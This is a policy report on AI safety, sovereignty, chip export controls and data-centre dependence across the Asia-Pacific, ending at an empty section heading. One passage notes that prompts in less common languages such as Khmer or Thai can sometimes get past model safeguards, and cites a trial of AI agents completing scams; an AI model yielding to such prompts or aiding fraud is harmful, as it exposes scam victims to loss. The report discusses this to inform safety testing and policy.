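# AI Safety and Technological Sovereignty in the Asia-Pacific: Governments, Regional Bodies and Civil Society

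## Countries, institutions and basic terms

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended or serious harm. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide how people build, supply and use AI within its borders. Governments across the Asia-Pacific pursue both. The two are hard to separate because a government can do little about the risks of a system it cannot inspect, and most governments in the region rely on foreign systems. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) traces much of the world's critical AI infrastructure to a few dominant companies, mainly American and Chinese. Non-governmental groups, from research nonprofits to trade unions, try to influence government policy on both safety and sovereignty.

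### The countries

This report covers China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, the eleven states of Southeast Asia, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands. Asia and the Pacific hold over 55% of the world's people and more than half of its AI users, according to *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), a press release from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while across much of Asia the share was probably below 10%.

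China is the region's one leading AI power. Okolo and Raji treat it as the notable exception to the West's hold on computing power, data and expertise, and they cite figures that give it 69.7% of the world's AI patents, against 14.2% for the United States. (Patents are a poor guide to who has the best models, but the gap between these two countries and everyone else is real enough.)

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are rich and have their own AI industries, though smaller than China's. Japan has invested in domestic computing capacity and Japanese-language models while staying closely tied to its allies' technology, according to *Sovereignty in the age of AI*, by Barasa and Tay, advisers at the Tony Blair Institute, a nonprofit that counsels governments. South Korea has large developers in Naver and LG. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, which gives the island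 influence that its own models would not. Australia and New Zealand are also rich, but they buy far more AI than they build.

India is the largest of the developing economies. Its government uses the country's size to steer the market through public digital infrastructure, data rules and coordinated public demand, and has not tried to reproduce the most advanced AI systems from end to end. Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia have less leverage, but all five had published national AI strategies by mid-2025, according to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025).

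Other states have more urgent things to pay for. Myanmar is in a civil war, Timor-Leste is still setting up basic infrastructure and services, and Laos has nationwide infrastructure problems. Most Pacific island states, with their small populations and budgets, are probably closest to this group. Brunei is one of the richest countries in Southeast Asia but still had no national AI strategy in mid-2025, so money does not explain everything.

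Countries' commitments to responsible AI vary widely even within Southeast Asia. The 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores these commitments from a human-rights perspective, ranked Singapore 11th in the world and placed Laos and Myanmar in the bottom 15%. Chua and colleagues based their country profiles on desk research and six roundtables with just over 30 panellists, so the profiles reflect what insiders thought worth raising in 2024 and early 2025. The profiles are a primer and have gaps.

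### Safety, security and risk

"AI safety" has no settled meaning. Chua and colleagues call the concept "nebulous" before offering a set of working definitions, which are the most useful ones for the region:

- **AI safety** means preventing unintended harm from AI systems, both in how developers design and release them and in how people then use, control and govern them.
- **AI security** is narrower: protecting AI systems from outside threats, such as cyberattacks or inputs that someone has crafted to fool them.
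- **Responsible AI**, or trustworthy AI, overlaps with safety but puts the stress on ethical governance, human rights and public trust.
- **Frontier AI** means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.
- **Catastrophic risks** are unlikely but enormous, such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation, possibly through loss of human control.
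- **Societal risks** are likelier and more ordinary: job losses, misinformation, tension between communities.

The set of models that count as frontier models changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was arguably one in 2022 and was commonplace three years later, so a rule that names particular models will go out of date quickly.

Safety in this sense is also broad, and includes fairness, transparency and accountability. Chua and colleagues even count a language model for Khmer, Cambodia's national language, as a safety initiative, because it gives Khmer speakers fairer access to AI. They leave out measures with a mainly economic purpose, such as subsidies to attract developers. Someone who works on controlling very powerful systems may use "safety" for a much smaller set of problems, so two officials can agree that safety matters but mean different things by it.

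The definition of catastrophic risk specifies a low probability, but people disagree about how likely such risks are. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the American AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing off humanity at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It seems better to define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and leave its likelihood open.

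Suppose a fraudster uses a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person's face and voice, to pose as a company's finance director on a video call and gets a clerk in Manila to transfer money. On the broad view, this is a societal harm from the use of AI, and therefore a matter of AI safety. Read strictly, "unintended harm" would exclude it, since the fraudster intended the harm, but Chua and colleagues don't read it that way, since AI-enabled scams are among the main concerns in their profile of Singapore. Bengio and colleagues also cover such scams, but classify them as criminal activity under malicious use, separate from malfunctions such as loss of control. The police would call it fraud. It is also a matter of AI security in the narrow sense if the deepfake had to get past a bank's automatic face check, but otherwise nobody has attacked an AI system.

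The label affects how officials respond. Those who think of the case as AI safety will look to an AI law or agency, while those who think of it as crime will look to the police and the banks, and may sincerely report that their country has no significant AI safety problem.

### Sovereignty and the AI stack

People use "AI sovereignty" in two senses. In one, a country is sovereign if it owns what its AI depends on. In the other, it is sovereign if it can choose between suppliers, set the rules they work under and leave them if it has to. Barasa and Tay hold the second view, which they call agency, and they associate the first with much of Europe and North America. The sense a government has in mind greatly affects what it spends money on.

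Sovereignty in either sense is a matter of degree. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats it as a continuum across data, computing power, models and norms, so a country can be strong in one and weak in another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide and act). For example, a ministry might own a data centre but still need a foreign supplier's engineers to diagnose faults.

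*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes AI sovereignty from three related terms that can be confused with it. Data sovereignty is about whose laws apply to the data of citizens and the state. Cloud sovereignty is about where a cloud service keeps its machines and who can get into them. Digital sovereignty is the broadest of the three and covers a country's control over its information systems in general.

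Arguments about ownership usually refer to the AI stack, meaning all the hardware and software that make up a complete AI system. Its layers are:

- **Energy:** the electricity that powers and cools the machines.
- **Chips:** the specialised processors that train and run models.
- **Data centres:** the buildings that house the chips, with their cooling and network connections.
- **Cloud services:** computing power and software for rent over the internet.
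- **Models:** the trained systems that produce text, images, predictions or actions.
- **Data:** the text, speech, images and records that developers use to train and test models.
- **Applications:** the products people actually use, such as a chatbot for a tax office.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws on research that found Nvidia, the American chip company, to be one of the earliest and main promoters of "sovereign AI". Nvidia has a commercial interest in the ownership sense of the term, since a country that wants its own AI stack will need chips.

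A sovereign model is one that a national or regional body builds or adapts, usually for local languages. SEA-LION, a family of models from the national programme AI Singapore, covers languages including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, regardless of its licence terms, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are available. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training and testing AI. National languages can be low-resource, as Khmer, Lao and Burmese are.

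### Governments and their institutions

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental body, has eleven members and decides by consensus. Its AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) is a platform for cooperation on training, regulatory preparation and safeguards, with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). Its Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) deals mainly with digital trade, data flows and payments but also covers AI. The Business Times' *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* describes DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy.

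An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. One of its methods is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Singapore's institute is based at a university, unlike the American and British institutes, which are part of government.

Most of the region's larger states are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real diplomatic or economic weight. Both the United States and China invite them to join AI initiatives. Indonesia and Laos are founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which has its headquarters in Shanghai (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have signed a declaration on AI supply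 chains under Pax Silica, an American initiative (News, 2026, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*). Some also support initiatives led by neither country. Australia and Singapore, for example, joined a call from Finland and Norway for stronger safeguards on frontier AI (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*).

### Civil-society organisations

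A civil-society organisation is a non-governmental, non-commercial body, but the boundary is not always clear. For example, Bengio and colleagues list NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, among their civil-society reviewers, alongside research institutes and charities. Five kinds of civil-society organisation work on AI in the region.

Safety nonprofits work directly on the risks of AI. AI Safety Asia (AISA), which Chua co-founded in 2024, focuses on governance. It produced the 2025 study with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. WhiteBox Research in Manila tries to develop more researchers in AI safety and in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

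Digital-rights groups' work on AI grew out of earlier campaigns on privacy, surveillance and free expression. Unions took up AI out of concern for jobs and working conditions, a pressing issue in the Philippines, where outsourcing and related services employ around 1.3 million people in work that AI could take over.

Community bodies include language associations, neighbourhood groups and volunteer networks. The Ambit, a grassroots initiative in the Philippines, brought people together on responsible AI for 15 months with no formal funding. Think tanks do research and advise governments. Some take money from governments or companies, so it is worth checking who funds a think tank before treating it as independent.

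### Chronology

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom.
- **February 2024:** ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics.
- **May 2024:** AI summit in Seoul.
- **November 2024:** launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco.
- **January 2025:** expanded ASEAN guide, covering generative AI.
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **July 2025:** China proposes the World AI Cooperation Organization.
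- **October 2025:** ASEAN declaration creating ASEAN AI SAFE; Timor-Leste joins ASEAN.
- **January 2026:** ASEAN digital ministers meet in Hanoi; Kuala Lumpur to host the AI SAFE secretariat.
- **February 2026:** India AI Impact Summit and New Delhi Declaration.
- **16 July 2026:** 29 countries sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- **21 September 2026:** joint call for stronger safeguards on frontier AI.
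- **26 September 2026:** Singapore raises the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.
- **14 November 2026:** ASEAN members sign DEFA in Manila.
- **15 November 2026:** San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains.
- **19 November 2026:** leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) adopt the Shenzhen Outlook.

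## Which AI risks governments put first

Because "AI safety" covers so much, a government that takes it up has to decide where to start. The choice depends mostly on where the country earns its money, whom it fears and how many capable officials it can spare. A country that lives off call centres will see a jobs problem where a country with a powerful neighbour sees a data problem, even if both buy the same chatbots from the same American firms. Capacity matters in a different way, since it limits how many of its worries a government can act on. A policy tracker run by AISA had counted 45 AI policy documents for Singapore since 2020 by mid-2025, against 23 for the Philippines and 12 for Malaysia. (The counts are crude. They include ASEAN documents and policies that have nothing to do with safety.)

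### The roundtable study of Southeast Asia

The fullest evidence on Southeast Asian priorities comes from Chua and colleagues, who drew on six roundtables that AISA held between September 2024 and March 2025. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, and the other eight countries shared three. More than 1,000 people took part, mostly as listeners. The study reports over 30 panellists in its main text and 29 in its methods appendix. AISA chose them for their expertise, with at least one for each country. The researchers sent each country profile back to the panellists for review.

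They drew four themes from the profiles:

- **Shared interest, different angles.** Every government thinks AI matters and wants the economic gains, but each sees the technology through its own circumstances.
- **Pragmatism.** Officials adapt frameworks from abroad. Brunei's working group drafted an ethics guide in three months, with principles much like ASEAN's. Safety also tends to come second to economic policy, partly because the gains look more certain than the science of AI safety.
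- **Diversity that cuts both ways.** Different priorities can block a body that decides by consensus, though they also give its members something to learn from each other.
- **Common obstacles.** These include poor data, weak cybersecurity, tight budgets, a shortage of specialists and agencies with overlapping mandates.

AISA titled the series "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", where "x-risks" is short for existential, or catastrophic, risks. It asked all participants how governments should divide their resources between existential and societal risks, and close to 70% favoured societal risks.

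The 70% figure doesn't measure Southeast Asian public opinion, because the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI safety and the question presented the two kinds of risk as competing. It also can't show whether Indonesians differ from Cambodians or what governments spend. The direction of the bias is unclear. People who go to AI safety events probably worry more about extinction than their neighbours do, which would make 70% too low, but a series built around the contrast between the two risks may also have drawn people who came to argue the other side.

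The panels have a similar problem. Only one of the three speakers listed for the Philippine session worked for a Philippine institution. Chua and colleagues admit that civil-society panellists mostly discussed government policy and said little about their own work, possibly because officials were in the room.

### Priorities within Southeast Asia

Job losses are the main AI concern in the Philippines. Outsourcing and related services make up about 9% of the economy, and Chua and colleagues cite a 2018 forecast by Oxford Economics and Cisco that the country would lose up to 1.1 million jobs. The forecast predates ChatGPT by four years, so the number is of little use now, but the concern is still relevant. One of the four general AI bills before the Philippine Congress in 2025 would have created a bureau partly to prevent job losses. The four bills covered misinformation, data protection and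 cybersecurity much less than jobs. Panellists said that protections for formal employees would exclude the country's many gig and informal workers.

Vietnam, which is in a difficult geopolitical position, treats data protection and cybersecurity as a pillar of AI safety. Its 2021 AI strategy never mentions a need for safety governance, but the government's interest in safety shows in its rules on personal data, including the transfer of Vietnamese data abroad. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) supports this concern, describing the region's governments as frequent targets of Chinese cyber espionage.

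Malaysia sees AI as a way to reach high-income status, so it worries most about missing out. The most visible result is a boom in data-centre construction. Panellists raised concerns about the centres' electricity and water use, and warned that safety work could lose out to investment when resources are short. Malaysia has also addressed safety by proposing ASEAN AI SAFE. Experts on the Malaysian, Indonesian and Singaporean panels reported a growing view that responsible AI development requires safety measures and that these need not slow it down, though it is unclear whether this view would last if a large investor objected.

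Singapore can work on more risks at once, largely because it has the money and staff. Scams are a high everyday priority because it is a financial centre with an open economy and is moving quickly towards cashless payment. It also works on frontier AI, through its safety institute and tests of how well models' safeguards work in languages other than English. It probably also helps that a small trading state can get larger ones to listen by being useful on a subject they care about.

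In Myanmar and Timor-Leste, discussion of AI risk centres on misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, profiteers posted fabricated videos of the damage to attract clicks, and several went viral. Timor-Leste released a draft cybercrime law only in 2024. In 2023, UNDP estimated that 48.3% of the country's people were in poverty, using a measure combining health, education and living standards. Panellists in the Timorese discussion gave basic digital literacy and privacy law much higher priority than anything specific to AI.

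Myanmar's military government is also a source of risk itself. The Safe City project in Mandalay uses AI to recognise faces and number plates. Its official purpose is public safety, but critics say the military uses it to identify and suppress dissidents. Official lists of Myanmar's AI risks are likely to omit this one.

### Priorities in the rest of the region

Outside Southeast Asia, governments' priorities have to be inferred from the laws they have passed, the work they have funded and the agreements they have signed. This evidence is rougher, because governments sign agreements for many reasons.

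India ranks access and inclusion among its main AI concerns. The first global AI summit, in 2023, had "safety" in its name, while the one India hosted in February 2026 had "impact". India announced a safety institute in January 2025, but Chua and colleagues describe its purpose as addressing safety challenges across a country of great social, economic and linguistic diversity. On this view, safety problems include a health chatbot that gives bad answers in Bhojpuri or that only city-dwellers can reach.

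The governments of Japan and South Korea fear falling behind in AI. Japan's AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the technology, and South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. In an Ipsos survey (2026), 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but 55% expected it to make the job market worse and only 14% expected it to make it better. A policy aimed at competitiveness does little for people who are worried about jobs.

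China's leaders tie AI safety to social stability and to development. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a politically unwelcome answer counts as a safety failure, alongside the discrimination and privacy breaches that other governments would recognise. Chinese officials also treat a failure to develop as a danger. China has still taken part in discussions of catastrophic risk, and in 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

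Australia, like Singapore, pays attention to both frontier and everyday risks. Its government joined the September 2026 call for stronger safeguards on frontier AI, while the public has more everyday worries. Ipsos found that more Australians expect AI to hurt their economy than to help it.

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of just over 300,000 people, lost its government computer network for weeks after a ransomware attack in November 2022. Officials fell back on paper and private email accounts. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, does not require advanced AI. For a government in this position, the most pressing risk from AI is probably that it will make such attacks cheaper and more frequent, though this is an inference from Vanuatu's circumstances and not an official ranking.

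### Public opinion

*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that experts usually dominate discussion of new technologies and security, and that public opinion can easily be overlooked. Surveys help to correct this, although the broadest one is old.

*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a Cambridge policy brief by Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses the 2021 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup surveyed about 125,000 people in 121 countries. The poll asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In Southeast Asia, 33% said "mostly help", 27% said "mostly harm" and 40% gave neither answer. The world average for "mostly help" was 39%. People in Eastern Asia were far more hopeful, with 57% expecting help and 13% harm, according to *The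 world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* by Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funds the poll.

Views varied widely within Southeast Asia. About half of respondents in Vietnam (50%), Thailand (49%) and Singapore (48%) expected AI to help, but in Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia pessimists outnumbered optimists. Views differed even more by education, with 53% of people with tertiary education expecting AI to help, against 26% of those with only primary schooling. Fewer women (30%) than men (36%) were hopeful, with a gap of 17 percentage points in Cambodia and almost none in Thailand.

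Roupakia and colleagues also found that 43% of Southeast Asians were "very worried" about theft of their personal data, about double the global average, and that these people were less hopeful about AI than those who were not worried. This partly supports governments that treat data protection as part of AI safety. But it is only a correlation, and Vietnam, which stresses data protection more than most, had the most optimistic public.

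All of these answers date from before ChatGPT. Interviewers introduced AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", so some people may have pictured robots. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the question only under 2021, not under 2023 or 2025, so the poll can't show how views have changed since.

Respondents in newer surveys are much more optimistic. In Ipsos's survey of March and April 2025, around 80% of respondents in Indonesia and Thailand said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. For Indonesia, this looks like a complete reversal. Some of the change is surely real, but the two surveys differ too much to establish a trend. Ipsos asked about today's products, while the earlier survey asked about the next 20 years. Ipsos also relies largely on online samples, which in developing countries lean towards urban and educated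 people, and more educated people were already more optimistic in 2021.

Excitement and nervousness often go together, as the 2026 figures from Ipsos show:

| Country | Excited about AI | Nervous about AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% |

Excitement was highest in China, at 83%, while Japan was low on both measures. The share of people who said they use tools they don't fully trust ranged from 52% in Australia to 79% in China.

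These numbers are hard to reconcile with the popular view that Asia is relaxed and confident about AI. The trade publication CRN Asia, in *Asia loves AI. Governing it is a different story* (2026), put Southeast Asian nervousness well below the 2025 global average of 52%. By 2026, Thailand and Singapore were clearly above 52% and Malaysia was close to it. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

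Southeast Asians stand out for their trust in their own governments to regulate AI. CRN Asia reports 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand, against an average of 54% across 30 countries. Answers about trusting the government may be less reliable where criticising it is risky. High trust may make it easier for a government to put growth first. People are warier of the United States and China, which supply most of the models. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27% trusted China, against 53% for the European Union.

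The most recent evidence on how AI ranks against other worries comes from a poll by the research firm Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. Just over a third of the more than 18,000 respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll covered 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Vietnam. "AI development" is a broad category, so respondents may have had different risks in mind, from job losses to extinction.

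### Present harms or catastrophic risk

Most of the roundtable participants thought a poorer country should deal with present harms before it thinks about catastrophic risk, and there is a good case for this. Scams and fabricated videos are hurting people now, and the remedies are fairly well understood, whereas even rich countries have no settled strategy for catastrophic risk. If a ministry has only a handful of people who understand AI, assigning some of them to prepare for a summit on superintelligence leaves fewer to draft the privacy law.

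The strongest part of the case is that some governments may have little influence over the risk of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a government's efforts could lower its probability by d, those efforts are worth d × L. However large L is, the product is small if d is close enough to zero, and it is hard to see how an official in Vientiane could change the way a Californian company trains its models. Spending the same money on securing hospital computers has a much more certain return.

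The best reply is that the arithmetic is right but d is larger than it looks. A country can back a common position or vote in an international body for very little money, and many small countries together have some influence. Chua and colleagues suggest something similar, with ASEAN taking on catastrophic risk so that national governments can work on more immediate problems. Some preparation also helps with both kinds of risk, since a hospital that can run without its network will cope better with an ordinary ransomware attack and with something far worse.

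If the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate of 10%, governments can't wait until their countries are richer to address it, because frontier AI development will continue in the meantime. Timor-Leste, for example, is still finishing its cybercrime law.

The present-harms argument seems right that a poor country should spend nearly all of its AI safety money on harms it can reduce itself. It seems wrong about diplomacy, because the country gives up very little by also supporting limits on the most dangerous systems. Leaving the matter to ASEAN is risky, though, since each of its eleven governments may assume that somebody else is watching.

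### Countries that only use frontier AI

A related argument is that a country that doesn't build frontier AI is still exposed to its failures. Ee and Kraprayoon go further and argue that exclusion from international talks leaves Southeast Asia more vulnerable. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

The harm a model does depends on who uses it and how well the victims can protect themselves, wherever its developer is based. Ee and Kraprayoon's main example is the scam centres of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where by one UN estimate hundreds of thousands of people work, many of them trafficked. AI lets a scammer hold several conversations at once, clone voices and fake video calls. Prompts in less common languages can also sometimes get past safeguards that work in English. Anyone in the world can exploit this weakness, since translation tools let people write prompts in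 Khmer or Thai without speaking either language.

Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in February 2025, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were still unreliable. In one trial they cited, agents completed a scam from start to finish only 36% of the time. Agents have since improved a great deal, so this part of the argument is stronger now.

Many people in the region hardly use AI, which protects them from some failures, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not from misuse by others. A pensioner in rural Laos can lose her savings to an AI-assisted fraud even if she has never used a chatbot.

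The claim about taking part in international AI talks is weaker. Thailand and Vietnam did not attend the Bletchley Park summit, but Singapore chaired a session there and still has a serious scam problem. A bank's checks or a suspicious relative stops a fraudulent transfer, so a sceptic can argue that exposure to frontier AI is one more reason to work on present harms. Most of Ee and Kraprayoon's examples (fraud, terrorist propaganda, espionage) fit that argument well and have little to do with loss of control. Their essay is also not independent of the roundtable study, because the Brookings Institution published both and Kraprayoon was a panellist at the session on Malaysia and Thailand.

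But the sceptic's programme needs some cooperation from abroad. To find out before criminals do whether a model's safeguards fail in Khmer, testers need access to the model before its release, and only the developer can grant that. This is a good reason for Southeast Asian governments to seek working relationships with developers and with the safety institutes that test their models, but a weaker reason to attend every summit.

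## Dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models

Governments in the region need more from foreign suppliers than early access to new models. Twice in 2026, the United States directly affected these governments by using export controls, its legal powers to restrict foreigners' access to American technology. In June it ordered an American company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of the world's most capable models. In November it restricted shipments of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries and the rental of such chips to Chinese companies anywhere. How vulnerable a government was to either measure depended on which parts of the AI stack it relied on others for.

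### Energy

Host governments have the most leverage over foreign companies when it comes to electricity, because the host country supplies it. New data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, must show how they will source their power. In late 2025 the state also banned two categories of data centre that need up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Residents have protested against one Johor complex, the first such protest in Malaysia.

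Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The energy ministry expects the whole country to need only 22,500 megawatts in 2027, with data centres taking 11% of it. By 2050 it expects 49,800 megawatts and a data centre share of 21%, as Bloomberg's *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* reports. Even that share is less than half of the approved data centres' maximum demand, so either many of them will never run at capacity or the forecast is far too low.

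Some developers probably reserve more power than they need. Malaysia will bill them for all the power they reserve, so a company that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 will pay for 100. It also plans a separate wholesale market for large users to protect the supply to households and factories.

### Chips and the American export rules

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, and Taiwanese factories make them using machines from ASML, a Dutch company with no competitor at the most advanced level. *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in the South Korean newspaper The Dong-Ilbo, presents ASML's position as a model for other countries because it gets the Netherlands a seat at every major negotiation on export controls. But the column also notes that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, stopped doing business with China's Huawei after the United States put Huawei on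 its export control list in 2019. American controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a country with its own chip factories still can't freely choose who buys from them.

Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced chips directly since 2022, but they could rent them. A Chinese developer could train its models remotely in a Malaysian data centre, for example, where the chips were legal. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year. Three quarters of those centres were in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If they are similar in size to the rest, Southeast Asia would host roughly 18% of China's computing power. The think tank says the total is hard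 to measure because cloud companies and their Chinese customers disclose little.

The US Department of Commerce moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, needs a licence if they know the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is small for an AI developer. Linked data centres count as one, and access rented through a middleman is also covered.

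The restriction still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years after delivery, it needs American permission. Centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social-media users see next.

Shipping the controlled chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the shipment appears in a monthly report. American officials decide case by case, partly by considering how well the country enforces export controls. Malaysia's own laws therefore affect whether Malaysian companies can get chips. The Commerce Department has also said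 it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions.

Malaysia has cooperated with American chip controls since July 2025, when it began requiring permits to move high-performance American AI chips through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes the policy as making Malaysia in effect an extension of those controls. When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to serve them. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. The company says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously".

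Buyers have few ways around the rule. They can order early, use weaker chips that the controls don't cover, or buy Chinese chips, which are not yet as good. An analyst at RHB, a Malaysian investment bank, expects chip orders for data centres already under construction to go ahead mostly as planned for six to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). He also thinks cloud companies may buy from more chipmakers in future, though other American chipmakers would be subject to the same controls.

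### Data centres in Malaysia

Malaysia is the region's clearest case of hosting AI infrastructure without owning most of it. Its data centre boom began after Singapore, short of land, water and power, stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Singapore resumed approvals in 2022 with strict limits. Johor, the Malaysian state across the border, offered cheaper land and electricity, and was close enough for data to reach Singapore in a few milliseconds. Industry estimates in Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* put Johor's data centre pipeline at around 5.7 gigawatts, compared with a projected capacity of 1.6 gigawatts in Singapore.

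By November 2026, 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating. In the first nine months of the year Malaysia approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), which was 35.2% of all approved investment. The United States was the largest foreign investor with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. (These three figures add up to more than the data-centre total, so they presumably include other industries.)

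Local builders won a record RM18.2 billion in data-centre construction contracts in 2026, but the lasting benefits are less clear. Jawa Pos' *Malaysia Gencar Tarik Investasi Data Center Berbasis AI* (2026) reports that the projects create few permanent jobs, mostly in maintenance and operations. Ng Sze Han, who is responsible for investment in the state of Selangor, has said that such projects "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". Selangor now requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

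Although Malaysia hosts the data centres, its trade ministry did not have details of their Chinese customers when the American rule took effect, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. Operators had never been required to disclose this information, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some only rent out space and power and may not know who is using the computers inside. The trade minister has said that some tenants imported chips and then re-exported them.

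Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and imports of controlled chips. Comparing the two might expose missing chips. However, Tom's Hardware, a technology site, warns that a building's power use alone isn't enough to work out how many chips it holds, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A wider data-centre bill is due in parliament in 2027.

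The owner of a data centre can stop expanding, favour other customers or leave. The host government can bargain best before it grants the power connection, because afterwards it also has to worry about a stranded investment. So far, Johor and Selangor have asked at that stage for cleaner power, less water use and more local suppliers. They could also ask for computing capacity for local universities and ministries, which would do more for sovereignty in either sense.

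### Cloud services

Most organisations get their computing power from a large American cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a Chinese one such as Alibaba. Google plans to spend US$15 billion on data centres and cloud operations in Malaysia over two years. Alibaba Cloud opened two data centres in Johor, which brought its total in Malaysia to five, its largest presence in Southeast Asia.

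A cloud company can suspend a customer, raise its prices or retire a service the customer depends on. It may also have to hand over customer data to a government. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can make American providers produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Storing data within the region, for example in Johor, Malaysia, therefore gives little protection from a government that has power over the company holding it.

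Barasa and Tay use the term "sovereignty-as-a-service" for local data centres and nominally domestic clouds that appear to give the customer control but offer no realistic way to leave. Their warning applies to governments that measure their independence by the number of servers inside their borders.

A ministry can reduce its dependence on a cloud provider through routine and fairly cheap measures. It can keep its own encryption keys and regular backups outside the provider's systems, avoid software that runs on only one cloud, and sign a contract that requires the provider to help it move. It should also rehearse the move, since an untested plan may well fail.

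### Models and the restricted releases of 2026

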